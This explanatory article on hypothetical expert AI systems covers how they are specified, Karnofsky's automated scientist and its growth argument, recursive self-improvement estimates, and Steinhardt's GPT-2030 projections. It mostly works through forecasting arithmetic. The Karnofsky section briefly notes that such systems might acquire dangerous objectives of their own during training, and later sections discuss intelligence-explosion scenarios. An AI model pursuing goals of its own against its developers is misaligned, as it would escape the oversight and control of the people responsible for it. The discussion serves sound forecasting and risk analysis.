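# Hypothetical expert AI systems in risk analysis, forecasting and policy

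## What an imagined expert AI is and how one is specified

An imagined expert AI is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds human experts across most fields of intellectual work and is described in enough detail to reason about. For example, a company might own a program that does the work of a good molecular biologist, a good tax lawyer and a good programmer, thinks ten times as fast as any of them, and runs as a million copies at once. Writers on AI risk have asked what the owner of such a system could do with it and what a government should have arranged beforehand. They have considered systems such as Holden Karnofsky's automated scientist, the system in Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes. Researchers also put such descriptions into surveys of experts,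 and governments build planning exercises around them.

The usual reason for planning around a system that does not exist is that precautions take time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind's safety researchers, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare defences against severe harm before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. Until they have that evidence, they have to work from a description of the system.

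### Thought experiment, forecast and scenario

Readers often take such a description for a prediction. Sometimes it is one, but the same description can do two other jobs.

A thought experiment supposes that the system exists and asks what follows. *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible*, under *Thought Experiments*, gives the usual stages: the thinker sets up an imaginary situation, "sees" what happens in it and draws a conclusion. The situation need not be likely. A forecast is a claim about likelihood and timing, for instance that there is a one in five chance of the company's program existing by 2032. A scenario is a course of events in which the system appears. For example, the company trains it in the spring and keeps it secret until autumn, a rival steals a copy, and ministers find out from a newspaper. Scenario writers need not think the scenario is the most likely future, because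 planners want something definite to rehearse and any one definite story is improbable.

Objections can be divided the same way. "Nobody will have this by 2032" is an objection to the forecast. "A million biologists would still have to wait for their cell cultures to grow" is an objection to the thought experiment, because it concerns whether the system would have the claimed effects, and it would hold even if the system arrived tomorrow. "Ministers would find out much sooner" is an objection to the scenario. Some objections apply to all three, such as a proof that no power grid could run a million copies. A forecast probability near zero makes a thought experiment less urgent but doesn't make it less valid.

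*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, gives an early example. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he inferred that it could also design better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records predictions about superintelligence, lists that forecast as wrong, but his inference does not depend on the date.

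The recent plan by Shah and colleagues combines the uses. They plan for a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Separately, they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They also assume that AI may speed up AI research, but that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and effort that go into them. They favour defences that fit today's training techniques because time may be short. Someone who expects such systems in 2050 therefore has grounds to question their choice of methods, but can still accept most of what they write about how criminals might misuse them.

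### Which experts, and in how many fields

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. The phrase goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and authors have disagreed since then about which humans and which tasks. Two papers define AGI by comparison with people who are not experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

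Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed the most useful scale for defining "expert" in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They grade systems by performance and generality. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Their September 2025 revision keeps the wording for "Expert" and only renames "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

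Morris and colleagues use "skilled" to mean that a system is compared only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits the paper's purpose of measuring general faculties such as memory and reasoning, but it would be a poor test of professional skill. If one adult in 500 can draft a sound commercial contract, a program could beat 99 percent of adults at the job and still be worse than every lawyer.

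Even the stricter standard is lower than the everyday use of "expert" suggests, since ten of every hundred working radiologists meet it. An imagined expert AI is unusual because of its breadth. Nobody is in the top tenth of radiologists, tax lawyers and programmers at once, and Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

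Breadth is also the vaguer half of the definition. Morris and colleagues require the stated performance on "most" tasks but decline to give a percentage, saying only that it would be very high and probably below 100. They also allow just two grades of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this in 2025 and proposed five grades. The criticism is fair, because two systems could both be labeled "Expert AGI" while one failed at negotiation and the other at experimental design, and an author reasoning about their effects on diplomacy or medicine would need to know which system had which weakness.

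### The properties an author has to settle

A specification is the list of properties that an author gives the system. It starts with skill and breadth. To complete it, the author also answers the questions below or says which ones are left open.

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Which fields, and what share of the tasks in each? |
| Skill | Better than which people, and by how much? |
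| Interfaces | Does it handle only text, or also screens, telephones and laboratory machines? |
| Autonomy | How long does it work usefully before it needs a person? |
| Speed | How many times faster than a person does it do the same mental work? |
| Copies | How many run at the same time? |
| Shared learning | Does what one copy learns reach the others, and how soon? |
| Physical reach | Does it control robots, or people who will act for it? |
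| Cost | What does an hour of its work cost? |
| Goals | Whose aims does it pursue, and does it have any of its own? |
| Owner | Who controls it: one company, a state, anybody with a download link? |
| Date | When does it exist, and what else exists by then? |

It is often better to leave a question open, because a conclusion that holds for any owner is more useful than one that holds for a single company. This causes problems when readers fill the gap without noticing. They do this most easily with goals, assuming that such a clever system must want something, or that it must be obedient because it is a product. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They also treat speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware. For interfaces, they recommend testing the whole system, including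 its tools, and acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence a tester credits to a model then varies with the software around it.

Autonomy is another property that high skill does not settle. Morris and colleagues give it a scale of its own, from no AI at all up to a fully autonomous agent, and they point out that designers may choose a low setting for a very capable system. (Confusingly, one step on that scale also bears the name "Expert". There it describes an AI that leads the work while a human gives guidance, whatever its percentile.)

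The most common measure related to autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, not how long the model runs, which may be minutes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The success rate matters as much as the length. If a job consists of ten such tasks in a row, with independent chances of success and no error correction, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on each task finishes the whole job about 11% of the time. At 50%, it finishes about one job in a thousand.

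Copies of an AI system can share learning in a way that people cannot. Genewein and colleagues observe that an operator can duplicate a digital system together with its memory, and that copies of one model can pool their experience and even the raw adjustments that training makes to them. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a forum post on Steinhardt's system, points out that the total experience grows with both the speed of each copy and the number of copies. But if a thousand copies each spend one day in a new job, they collect nearly three years of first-day experience, whereas a person's third year in a job builds on the second.

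Several of these properties depend on cost. If one copy costs $10,000 a year to run, a million copies cost $10 billion, which only a few companies and states could pay. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls each year to a quarter of its previous level. At that rate, the million copies would cost $625 million two years later, and many more owners could afford them. They caution that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, and that owners may use their machines for research instead of running copies. Moving the date by two years therefore usually also changes the cost, the number of copies and the plausible owners, even if the text doesn't mention it.

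### By effect, by trend or by stipulation

Authors arrive at their lists of properties by different routes, and each has its own weak point.

Some authors define the system by its effect, which spares them from guessing how it works inside. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Karnofsky defines his automated scientist in a similar way. Morris and colleagues object that economic value may miss parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and that a system can be capable of valuable work that law or custom keeps it from doing. A more general danger is circularity. If an author defines a system as one that greatly speeds up science, then it is true by definition that science speeds up when the system arrives. The substantive questions are whether such a system is possible and what faster science would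 bring.

Another way to specify an expert AI is to extrapolate measured trends, as Steinhardt does for GPT-2030. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on it by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Over ten years, that is a factor of ten billion. An advantage of this method is that critics can challenge each number, but the result is very sensitive to those numbers. At fivefold yearly growth, the ten-year factor is about ten million, a thousand times smaller. Inferring skill from computing power is harder, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities would grow exponentially with effective compute, only linearly, or somewhere in between.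 The trends also don't determine the system's goals or who owns it.

The last route is to stipulate a description. Genewein and colleagues do this for artificial superintelligence, which they require to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The 2010 limit stops the experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the problem. Stipulation lets an author choose exactly what to vary and what to hold fixed, so it suits thought experiments. But it does not guarantee that the properties can occur together, or that anyone would build the resulting system. Most of the well-known systems combine routes. For example, an author might base the speed and number of copies on a trend and stipulate the degree of autonomy.

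### Copies times speed

Quantity alone can change what a system achieves. Shah and colleagues remark that merely automating present human abilities, and then running them at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. The basic sum is short:

human-equivalent years of work per year = copies × speed multiplier

One million copies at ten times human speed and ten million copies at human speed both do ten million human-equivalent years of work in a year. For work that splits into independent pieces, such as checking ten million contracts, the two fleets are interchangeable. A specification should say whether a human year means a working year, because the choice can change the total more than fourfold. A person works perhaps 2,000 hours in a year, while a machine that never stops works 8,760.

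They differ when each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a research project has twenty such steps, and each takes a person six months of thought that can't be divided among several people. One person would need ten years, and one copy running at ten times human speed would need one year. The ten million copies at human speed would still need ten years, because they can't start a step until the previous one is finished. In practice, extra copies help somewhat, since they can try many approaches to a step at once.

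Waiting for people or experiments limits how much a system gains from speed. If the fast system needs a person's approval after every eight hours' worth of work, it reaches that point in 48 minutes, but if the reviewer answers once a day, it completes only one working day's worth of work per day. If each of the twenty steps takes three months of thought and three months of waiting for a laboratory result, the fast system cuts the thought to about nine days a step. The project still takes five and a half years, and it would take five even if the thought were instantaneous.

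## Karnofsky's automated scientist

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described an imagined expert AI almost entirely by the work it would do. In a 2021 blog post, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he calls it a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, which can "automate all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". The word "all" is important because computers already do a great deal of research work. Karnofsky points out that innovation still depends on people, whose number grows slowly.

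Karnofsky leaves most other properties of these systems unspecified, including their skill percentile, speed, number of copies and owner. He does not specify their goals either, though he warns that such systems might acquire dangerous objectives of their own during training. It is also unclear whether the systems could do physical work. Taken literally, the activities needed for science include pipetting and building test rigs, but his examples are mostly desk work, such as reading papers and designing experiments.

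Karnofsky chose this definition partly to avoid the "baggage" of the debate over artificial general intelligence. He thinks a narrower system would be enough to transform the world. A system that could not run a restaurant or comfort a patient would still count as PASTA if it could do everything that research requires.

The automated scientist could also be a group of systems. Karnofsky expects that companies might train some AIs to write papers, others to criticize blueprints or check for errors, and "manager" AIs to divide up the work. Without anyone planning the whole, separate products could each earn revenue and take over more tasks until some set of them covers everything that once required a human. A regulator waiting for the launch of a single very capable model might therefore miss its arrival.

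### From more researchers to faster growth

Karnofsky is interested in this one job because of an argument about economic growth. He sets it out in *The Duplicator*, using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. In standard economic models, output depends on how many people work, how much equipment they have, and how productive they are with it. People also have ideas, some of which raise productivity. In a farming society, the extra output feeds more children, who grow up and have ideas of their own. Each generation has more people thinking of ideas, so economic growth speeds up.

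Karnofsky thinks this pattern fits data on the world economy over the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that others dispute this. But over the last few hundred years growth has been roughly constant. He attributes the change to the demographic transition. As people became richer they had fewer children, so although ideas still raised output, more output no longer led to more people.

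With a Duplicator, people could use output to create more researchers directly. In Karnofsky's numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources, every ten units are enough to create one more duplicate, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. Growth starts slowly, but the numbers eventually become too large for his spreadsheet program. When he makes the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, the program can calculate about a thousand years of growth.

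PASTA would have the same effect if it were as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA. Ordinary competence would be enough if it could be copied cheaply, whereas I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine is cleverer than its makers. Karnofsky suggests that the economy, which now doubles every few decades, could then double every year or even every month until it reached limits such as the energy supply.

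### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

In a footnote, Karnofsky concedes that later ideas may be harder to find than earlier ones. In that case, adding researchers speeds up progress only if their number grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and they work only on making AI software more efficient. Each time they double its efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years, or 12 months, and leaves the company with 2,000 researchers. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, depending on how quickly the work gets harder.

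| Work per doubling, compared with the previous one | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

If the work grows by half each time, the loop accelerates until any number of doublings would fit into four years. That can't happen in reality, so at some point the researchers would run out of improvements or something else would hold them back. If the work triples, the company still reaches 32,000 researchers after five doublings, but that takes 13 years, and the next doubling will take more than seven.

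Even in the easiest case, a human team that stayed at 1,000 people would slow down, with successive doublings taking 12, 18 and 27 months. Copying therefore helps a lot, but the loop speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before.

The example also counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes a standard model for this, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

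### How much faster science would have to become

A commenter on Karnofsky's series objected that the definition of PASTA sets no minimum speed-up. A system that automated all research but made it only 10% faster would qualify, yet Karnofsky seems in places to assume that science would become many times faster. The commenter thought it quite likely that automation would come gradually, with growth rates much like today's. Scientists of the past might say that computers have already taken over most of their work, such as calculation and illustration, yet growth has not exploded. The step from 90% to 99% automation could also take years.

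Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been. His reasons were the feedback loop, the long-run history of growth, and the great potential of particular technologies. He did not call the conclusion self-evident or claim that his series had tightly proven it. This is a fair reply, but it means that the large speed-up depends on the growth argument and does not follow from the definition. The growth argument fails if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

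However, going from 90% to 99% automation cuts the human share of the work from a tenth to a hundredth, so the same scientists could support up to ten times as much research, provided that machines and laboratories kept up. If that tenfold increase took ten years, research would grow by about 26% a year; if it took thirty, by about 8%. For growth to stay at familiar rates, this last stage of automation would have to be very slow, or something other than human labour would have to limit research.

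### Putting a date on PASTA

Karnofsky also tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. PASTA was the kind he had in mind. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he argues against extrapolating from how impressive AI systems seem, because researchers disagree too much about that. He would rather track a measurable underlying quantity, just as someone who sees water heat up from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit can expect it to boil at 212, even though it isn't bubbling yet.

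For AI, the quantity was computing power. Karnofsky relied mainly on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which he summarizes in *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*. Cotra estimated how much it would cost to train a model to do the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford to do it.

She first assumed a model about ten times as large as a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. She then estimated how much practice the model would need. Models learn by trial and error, and a million tries take far more computing power when each try lasts weeks rather than a second. Reviewers disputed this part most, because many long tasks break down into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence, for example, can go on to write an essay.

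In 2021, training such a model on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars. Cotra projected falling chip prices, more efficient software and growing budgets to work out when the budget would cover the cost. She repeated this for several "anchors", one of which assumes that training takes as much computation as all animals have performed over the course of evolution.

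The method assumes that a big enough model with enough practice could learn science from textbooks and then extend it, but does not show that such a model would be PASTA. Karnofsky acknowledges that the practice may be prohibitively hard to set up, whatever the budget.

The report put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimates in 2021 were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A bet on these figures would be hard to settle because "qualitatively different" is so vague. When the same commenter pressed him, Karnofsky agreed that the concept was not ready to give to professional forecasters. He also defended the method in a follow-up post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised.

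Many forecasters now expect such systems much sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to AI research to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

The largest error concerned algorithms. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and relied mostly on one paper about image classifiers. She estimated an improvement of about 30% a year, but later data from the research group Epoch AI suggest that efficiency triples every year. With smaller errors also corrected, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than 3.6. At the higher rate, a trillionfold gap closes in less than 12 years instead of about 22. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model,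 the model gave a date of 2030.

Estimates have also moved in the other direction. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded that July, says that many experts pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward after coding agents improved at the end of the year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is a much lower bar than PASTA, since software engineering is only part of AI research, let alone science as a whole.

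### Measuring the loop in 2026

More recent work often applies Karnofsky's loop to AI research alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, describes AI researchers that build better AI researchers, and warns that a shortage of computing power or data could slow them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate whether that loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without growth in human staff or computing power. It concludes that the loop is probably not strong enough, or at least not yet.

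They describe the strength of the loop as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

Each term is an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of the terms is above 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1.

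Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be tripling every year, so the ratio is 1. This matches the middle row of the invented example, where each doubling needs twice as much work as the last.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points, which gives an elasticity of about 6.5 on their scale. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute does.

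Almost no direct evidence exists for the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research about 15% more productive.

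They then roughly estimate the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff reported in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

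At 9%, the product is about 0.6. Doubling the efficiency of AI software would then multiply research effort by only about 1.5, but the next doubling would need twice the effort. If one doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 16, unless the company also added people or chips.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because staff judged their own productivity and labour is only one input to research. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model that supplies the 16 points. A lower figure would put the loop even further below the threshold.

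The estimated return to research is a more serious weakness. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold yearly progress for the whole process. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below their 9%. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion could therefore be reversed by figures that only the AI companies have.

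Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, are similarly cautious in a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the current figure may be higher.

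*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify one another from one generation of systems to the next. Fast progress would not show that the number is above 1, because AI can improve quickly for other reasons. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

All these measurements concern AI that does part of the research, so they count against an imminent explosion more than against Karnofsky's thought experiment, in which AI does all of it. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, however, even full automation does not produce an intelligence explosion if ideas become hard enough to find or some other input runs short. I. J. Good had thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

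Their calibration also omits a step in Karnofsky's argument, in which extra output pays for more researchers. They model this step, with AI revenue buying more chips and data, but do not quantify it, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. A feedback loop that fades with a fixed stock of chips might continue if revenue from its products bought more.

They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies might then have an excellent automated AI researcher while drug trials and crop science continued at their old pace, and that would not yet be PASTA.

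## Steinhardt's GPT-2030: a system derived from trends

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to work out from measurements what a large language model would be like in 2030 if current trends held. He did this in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and called the hypothetical model GPT-2030. Karnofsky, by contrast, defined his automated scientist by the work it would do and left its speed and number of copies open.

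The system in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* thinks about five times as fast as a person. Its owner has enough computing power to get 1.8 million human-equivalent years of work out of it, and all its copies share what each one learns. It is better than almost anyone at programming, hacking and proving theorems, but it needs human help after several days' worth of work. Steinhardt expected developers to run short of text and to train models on other large collections of data, such as network traffic and molecular structures. This training might give GPT-2030 an intuition for proteins that no human has, but it might still handle physical objects poorly. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari on its own.

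Steinhardt gives a range for most of his numbers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his expectations, and warns that the ranges are probably too narrow.

### Extending the line

Steinhardt thought GPT-4 had surprised so many people because they tend to use zeroth-order forecasting, his term for looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. First-order forecasters measure how fast something has been changing, extend that rate into the future, and then look for reasons it might slow down or speed up.

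Steinhardt's course notes, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, show that assuming little change is often good enough. A student whose last three problem sets took 12 to 16 hours should expect the next one to take about 14, even if seven looks feasible on paper. But a British hospital manager who assumed little change in late February 2020 would have expected a normal March. The manager would have expected far more patients after plotting Covid cases on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and extending the line.

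The choice of quantity to extrapolate also matters. The number of available intensive care beds was hardly changing in late February, so extrapolating from it would have been just as misleading as not extrapolating at all.

Steinhardt had good data on training compute and some benchmark scores when he forecast GPT-2030, but much less on other properties. He was still very uncertain about speed after more than ten hours of studying model sizes and chip designs, and he calls his estimate of autonomy a very rough guess. So only part of the system is a first-order forecast.

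Trends also run into limits. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate it would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. The computing power behind the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018, and in early 2022 Steinhardt guessed that this trend would last four more years. For GPT-2030, he assumes a training run about 33,000 times as large as that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which works out to slower growth of about 2.8 times a year over the decade.

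### Five times human speed

Steinhardt compared the speed of people and models in words per minute. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. Silent thought is harder to measure because people think in clipped phrases. In the study he used, the rate is 380 words a minute counting only the clipped phrases, and about 4,200 if each is expanded into a full sentence. He chose 380 because most of the other figures are close to it. That is about 500 tokens a minute, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step.

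His team then timed existing models by having them count upwards from 1. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 1,641. Steinhardt expected future models to be larger, which would slow them down, but also expected better chips and software to speed them up. His median forecast was five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. He thought customers would gain little from speeds beyond about five times the human rate.

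The result depends heavily on the choice of 380 words a minute for human thought. With the full-sentence rate of 4,200 instead, GPT-2030 would work at less than half the speed of human thought, and its 1.8 million years of work would shrink to about 160,000. Steinhardt also notes that the estimate could be too high, because models use more words than people to make the same point, or too low, because models produce finished text and code, which people write far more slowly than they think. He suggests picturing a "sped-up worker" with an odd mix of skills instead of a sped-up human.

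Steinhardt's median forecast for GPT-2030's speed is about 42 tokens a second, which ordinary models had passed by the summer of 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, about six times the rate Steinhardt assumes for human thought. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, about nine times that rate.

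These tokens-per-second figures somewhat overstate how quickly current models finish a job, because the models often reason at length before they answer. If Claude Opus 5 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 200-token reply, the user waits about a minute and a half.

### Trading copies for speed

Steinhardt thought the owner could make GPT-2030 much faster by running fewer copies. By his rule, an owner who accepts k times less total output can make each copy k² times faster. With k = 5, each copy goes from 5 to 125 times human speed, but it replaces 125 of the slower copies, so total output falls to a fifth.

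He had derived the rule a year earlier in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. To produce one token, a large model multiplies its input by a series of matrices, which are tables of numbers. The operator can split each matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different chip, which processes a batch of requests together. If the operator makes both the side of the block and the batch k times smaller, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do, because the block shrinks in two dimensions and the batch shrinks as well. But with such small blocks, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data and does arithmetic at only 1/k of its full rate. Each multiplication is therefore k³/k = k² times faster.

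The derivation ignores latency, the fixed delay each time a chip starts a job or exchanges results with other chips. Steinhardt says that latency would eventually become the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* concludes that latency already prevents his rule from holding in practice. On one NVIDIA machine with eight chips, a common type of exchange takes at least 30 microseconds, even to share a single byte. If a model needed 160 such exchanges for each token, one for each matrix multiplication in a model of the kind Steinhardt considers, the delays alone would limit it to about 208 tokens a second, which is about 25 times his human rate and well below 125 times.

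Measurements also show that raising speed reduces total output much more than Steinhardt's rule implies. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, report a setup in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per chip from about 5,900 to 200. Output therefore fell about thirtyfold for a tenfold increase in speed, when under Steinhardt's rule it should have fallen about threefold. Shan and colleagues also describe new software that reaches almost 500 tokens a second on ordinary NVIDIA chips, but it serves only one request at a time on an eight-chip machine.

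Chips designed for speed can run models faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on hardware from the company Cerebras, or about 120 times Steinhardt's human rate. However, it is a smaller version of OpenAI's main coding model at the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*, it scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 77.3% for the full model. So a model can write at about the speed Steinhardt had in mind, but in this case the extra speed comes with lower quality, a tradeoff his rule does not include.

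### Where the 1.8 million years come from

Steinhardt bases the amount of work GPT-2030 could do on the training overhang, which is the work a model could do if its owner used the computing power from training to run it. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, and GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ to produce one token, so the same computing power could produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute, day and night, would take about 3,400 years to produce that many.

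Steinhardt then scales this up to 2030. One published projection put that year's largest training run at 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations, and the forecasting site Metaculus had a figure of 2.3 × 10²⁷ for the start of 2031. He uses a value in between, 10²⁸. The overhang grows by less than the 33,000-fold increase in training compute, because some of the increase goes into a bigger model, which takes more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for using training compute efficiently, model size and the amount of training data both grow with the square root of training compute. The overhang then grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180. He multiplies this by a further 4, because OpenAI had made GPT-3 about four times larger than was efficient for its training compute.

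Finally, he allows for a shortage of data. If high-quality text became a strict limit, the overhang might grow only eightfold by 2030. But if models generated many practice solutions and learned from the best ones, developers would use more computation for each piece of training data, and the overhang might grow 300-fold. He settles on an estimate of 100-fold growth.

| Step | Human-equivalent years |
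|---|---|
| GPT-3's training overhang | 3,400 |
| Times 4, for a model of efficient size | 13,600 |
| Times 180, if the scaling law holds | about 2.5 million |
| Times 100 instead, allowing for limited data | about 1.4 million |
| Steinhardt's stated median | 1.8 million |

The last two rows should match, but the overhang would have to grow about 132-fold to give 1.8 million years. The gap is small compared with Steinhardt's range of 0.4 to 10 million years, and none of his conclusions depends on it. The discrepancy is larger at the low end. He guesses that the overhang will grow 12- to 200-fold, but 12-fold growth gives only about 160,000 years, well below the bottom of his range.

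Other forecasters arrived at higher numbers. Karnofsky, following Ajeya Cotra's report, estimated that the computing power needed to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies of it for a year. He assumed a training run 100 times as large as Steinhardt's, but Steinhardt says he would have expected about 18 million copies from a run of that size.

Anyone who knows how much data a model was trained on can estimate its overhang. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so every trillion training tokens adds about 11,400 human-equivalent years to the overhang. GPT-2030 would need around 160 trillion training tokens to reach its projected overhang. Outsiders can't check whether the trend is holding for models whose developers keep the number of training tokens secret.

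### How many workers that is

Steinhardt counts nights and weekends in his years of work. If a working year is 2,000 hours, his 1.8 million years equal about 7.9 million working years, and the 1.4 million years calculated from his own factors equal about 6 million.

His claim that GPT-2030 could do all this in 2.4 months, because it runs at five times human speed, does not follow. If the owner uses as much computation to run the model as it took to train it, on the same chips at the same efficiency, the work takes as long as the training did. Faster copies use more computation per hour, so the chips can run fewer of them at once. Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt assumes that training lasts no more than 1.2 years and infers that the company can run 1.5 million copies at human speed. That is equivalent to 300,000 copies at five times human speed, which would need 1.2 years to do the work.

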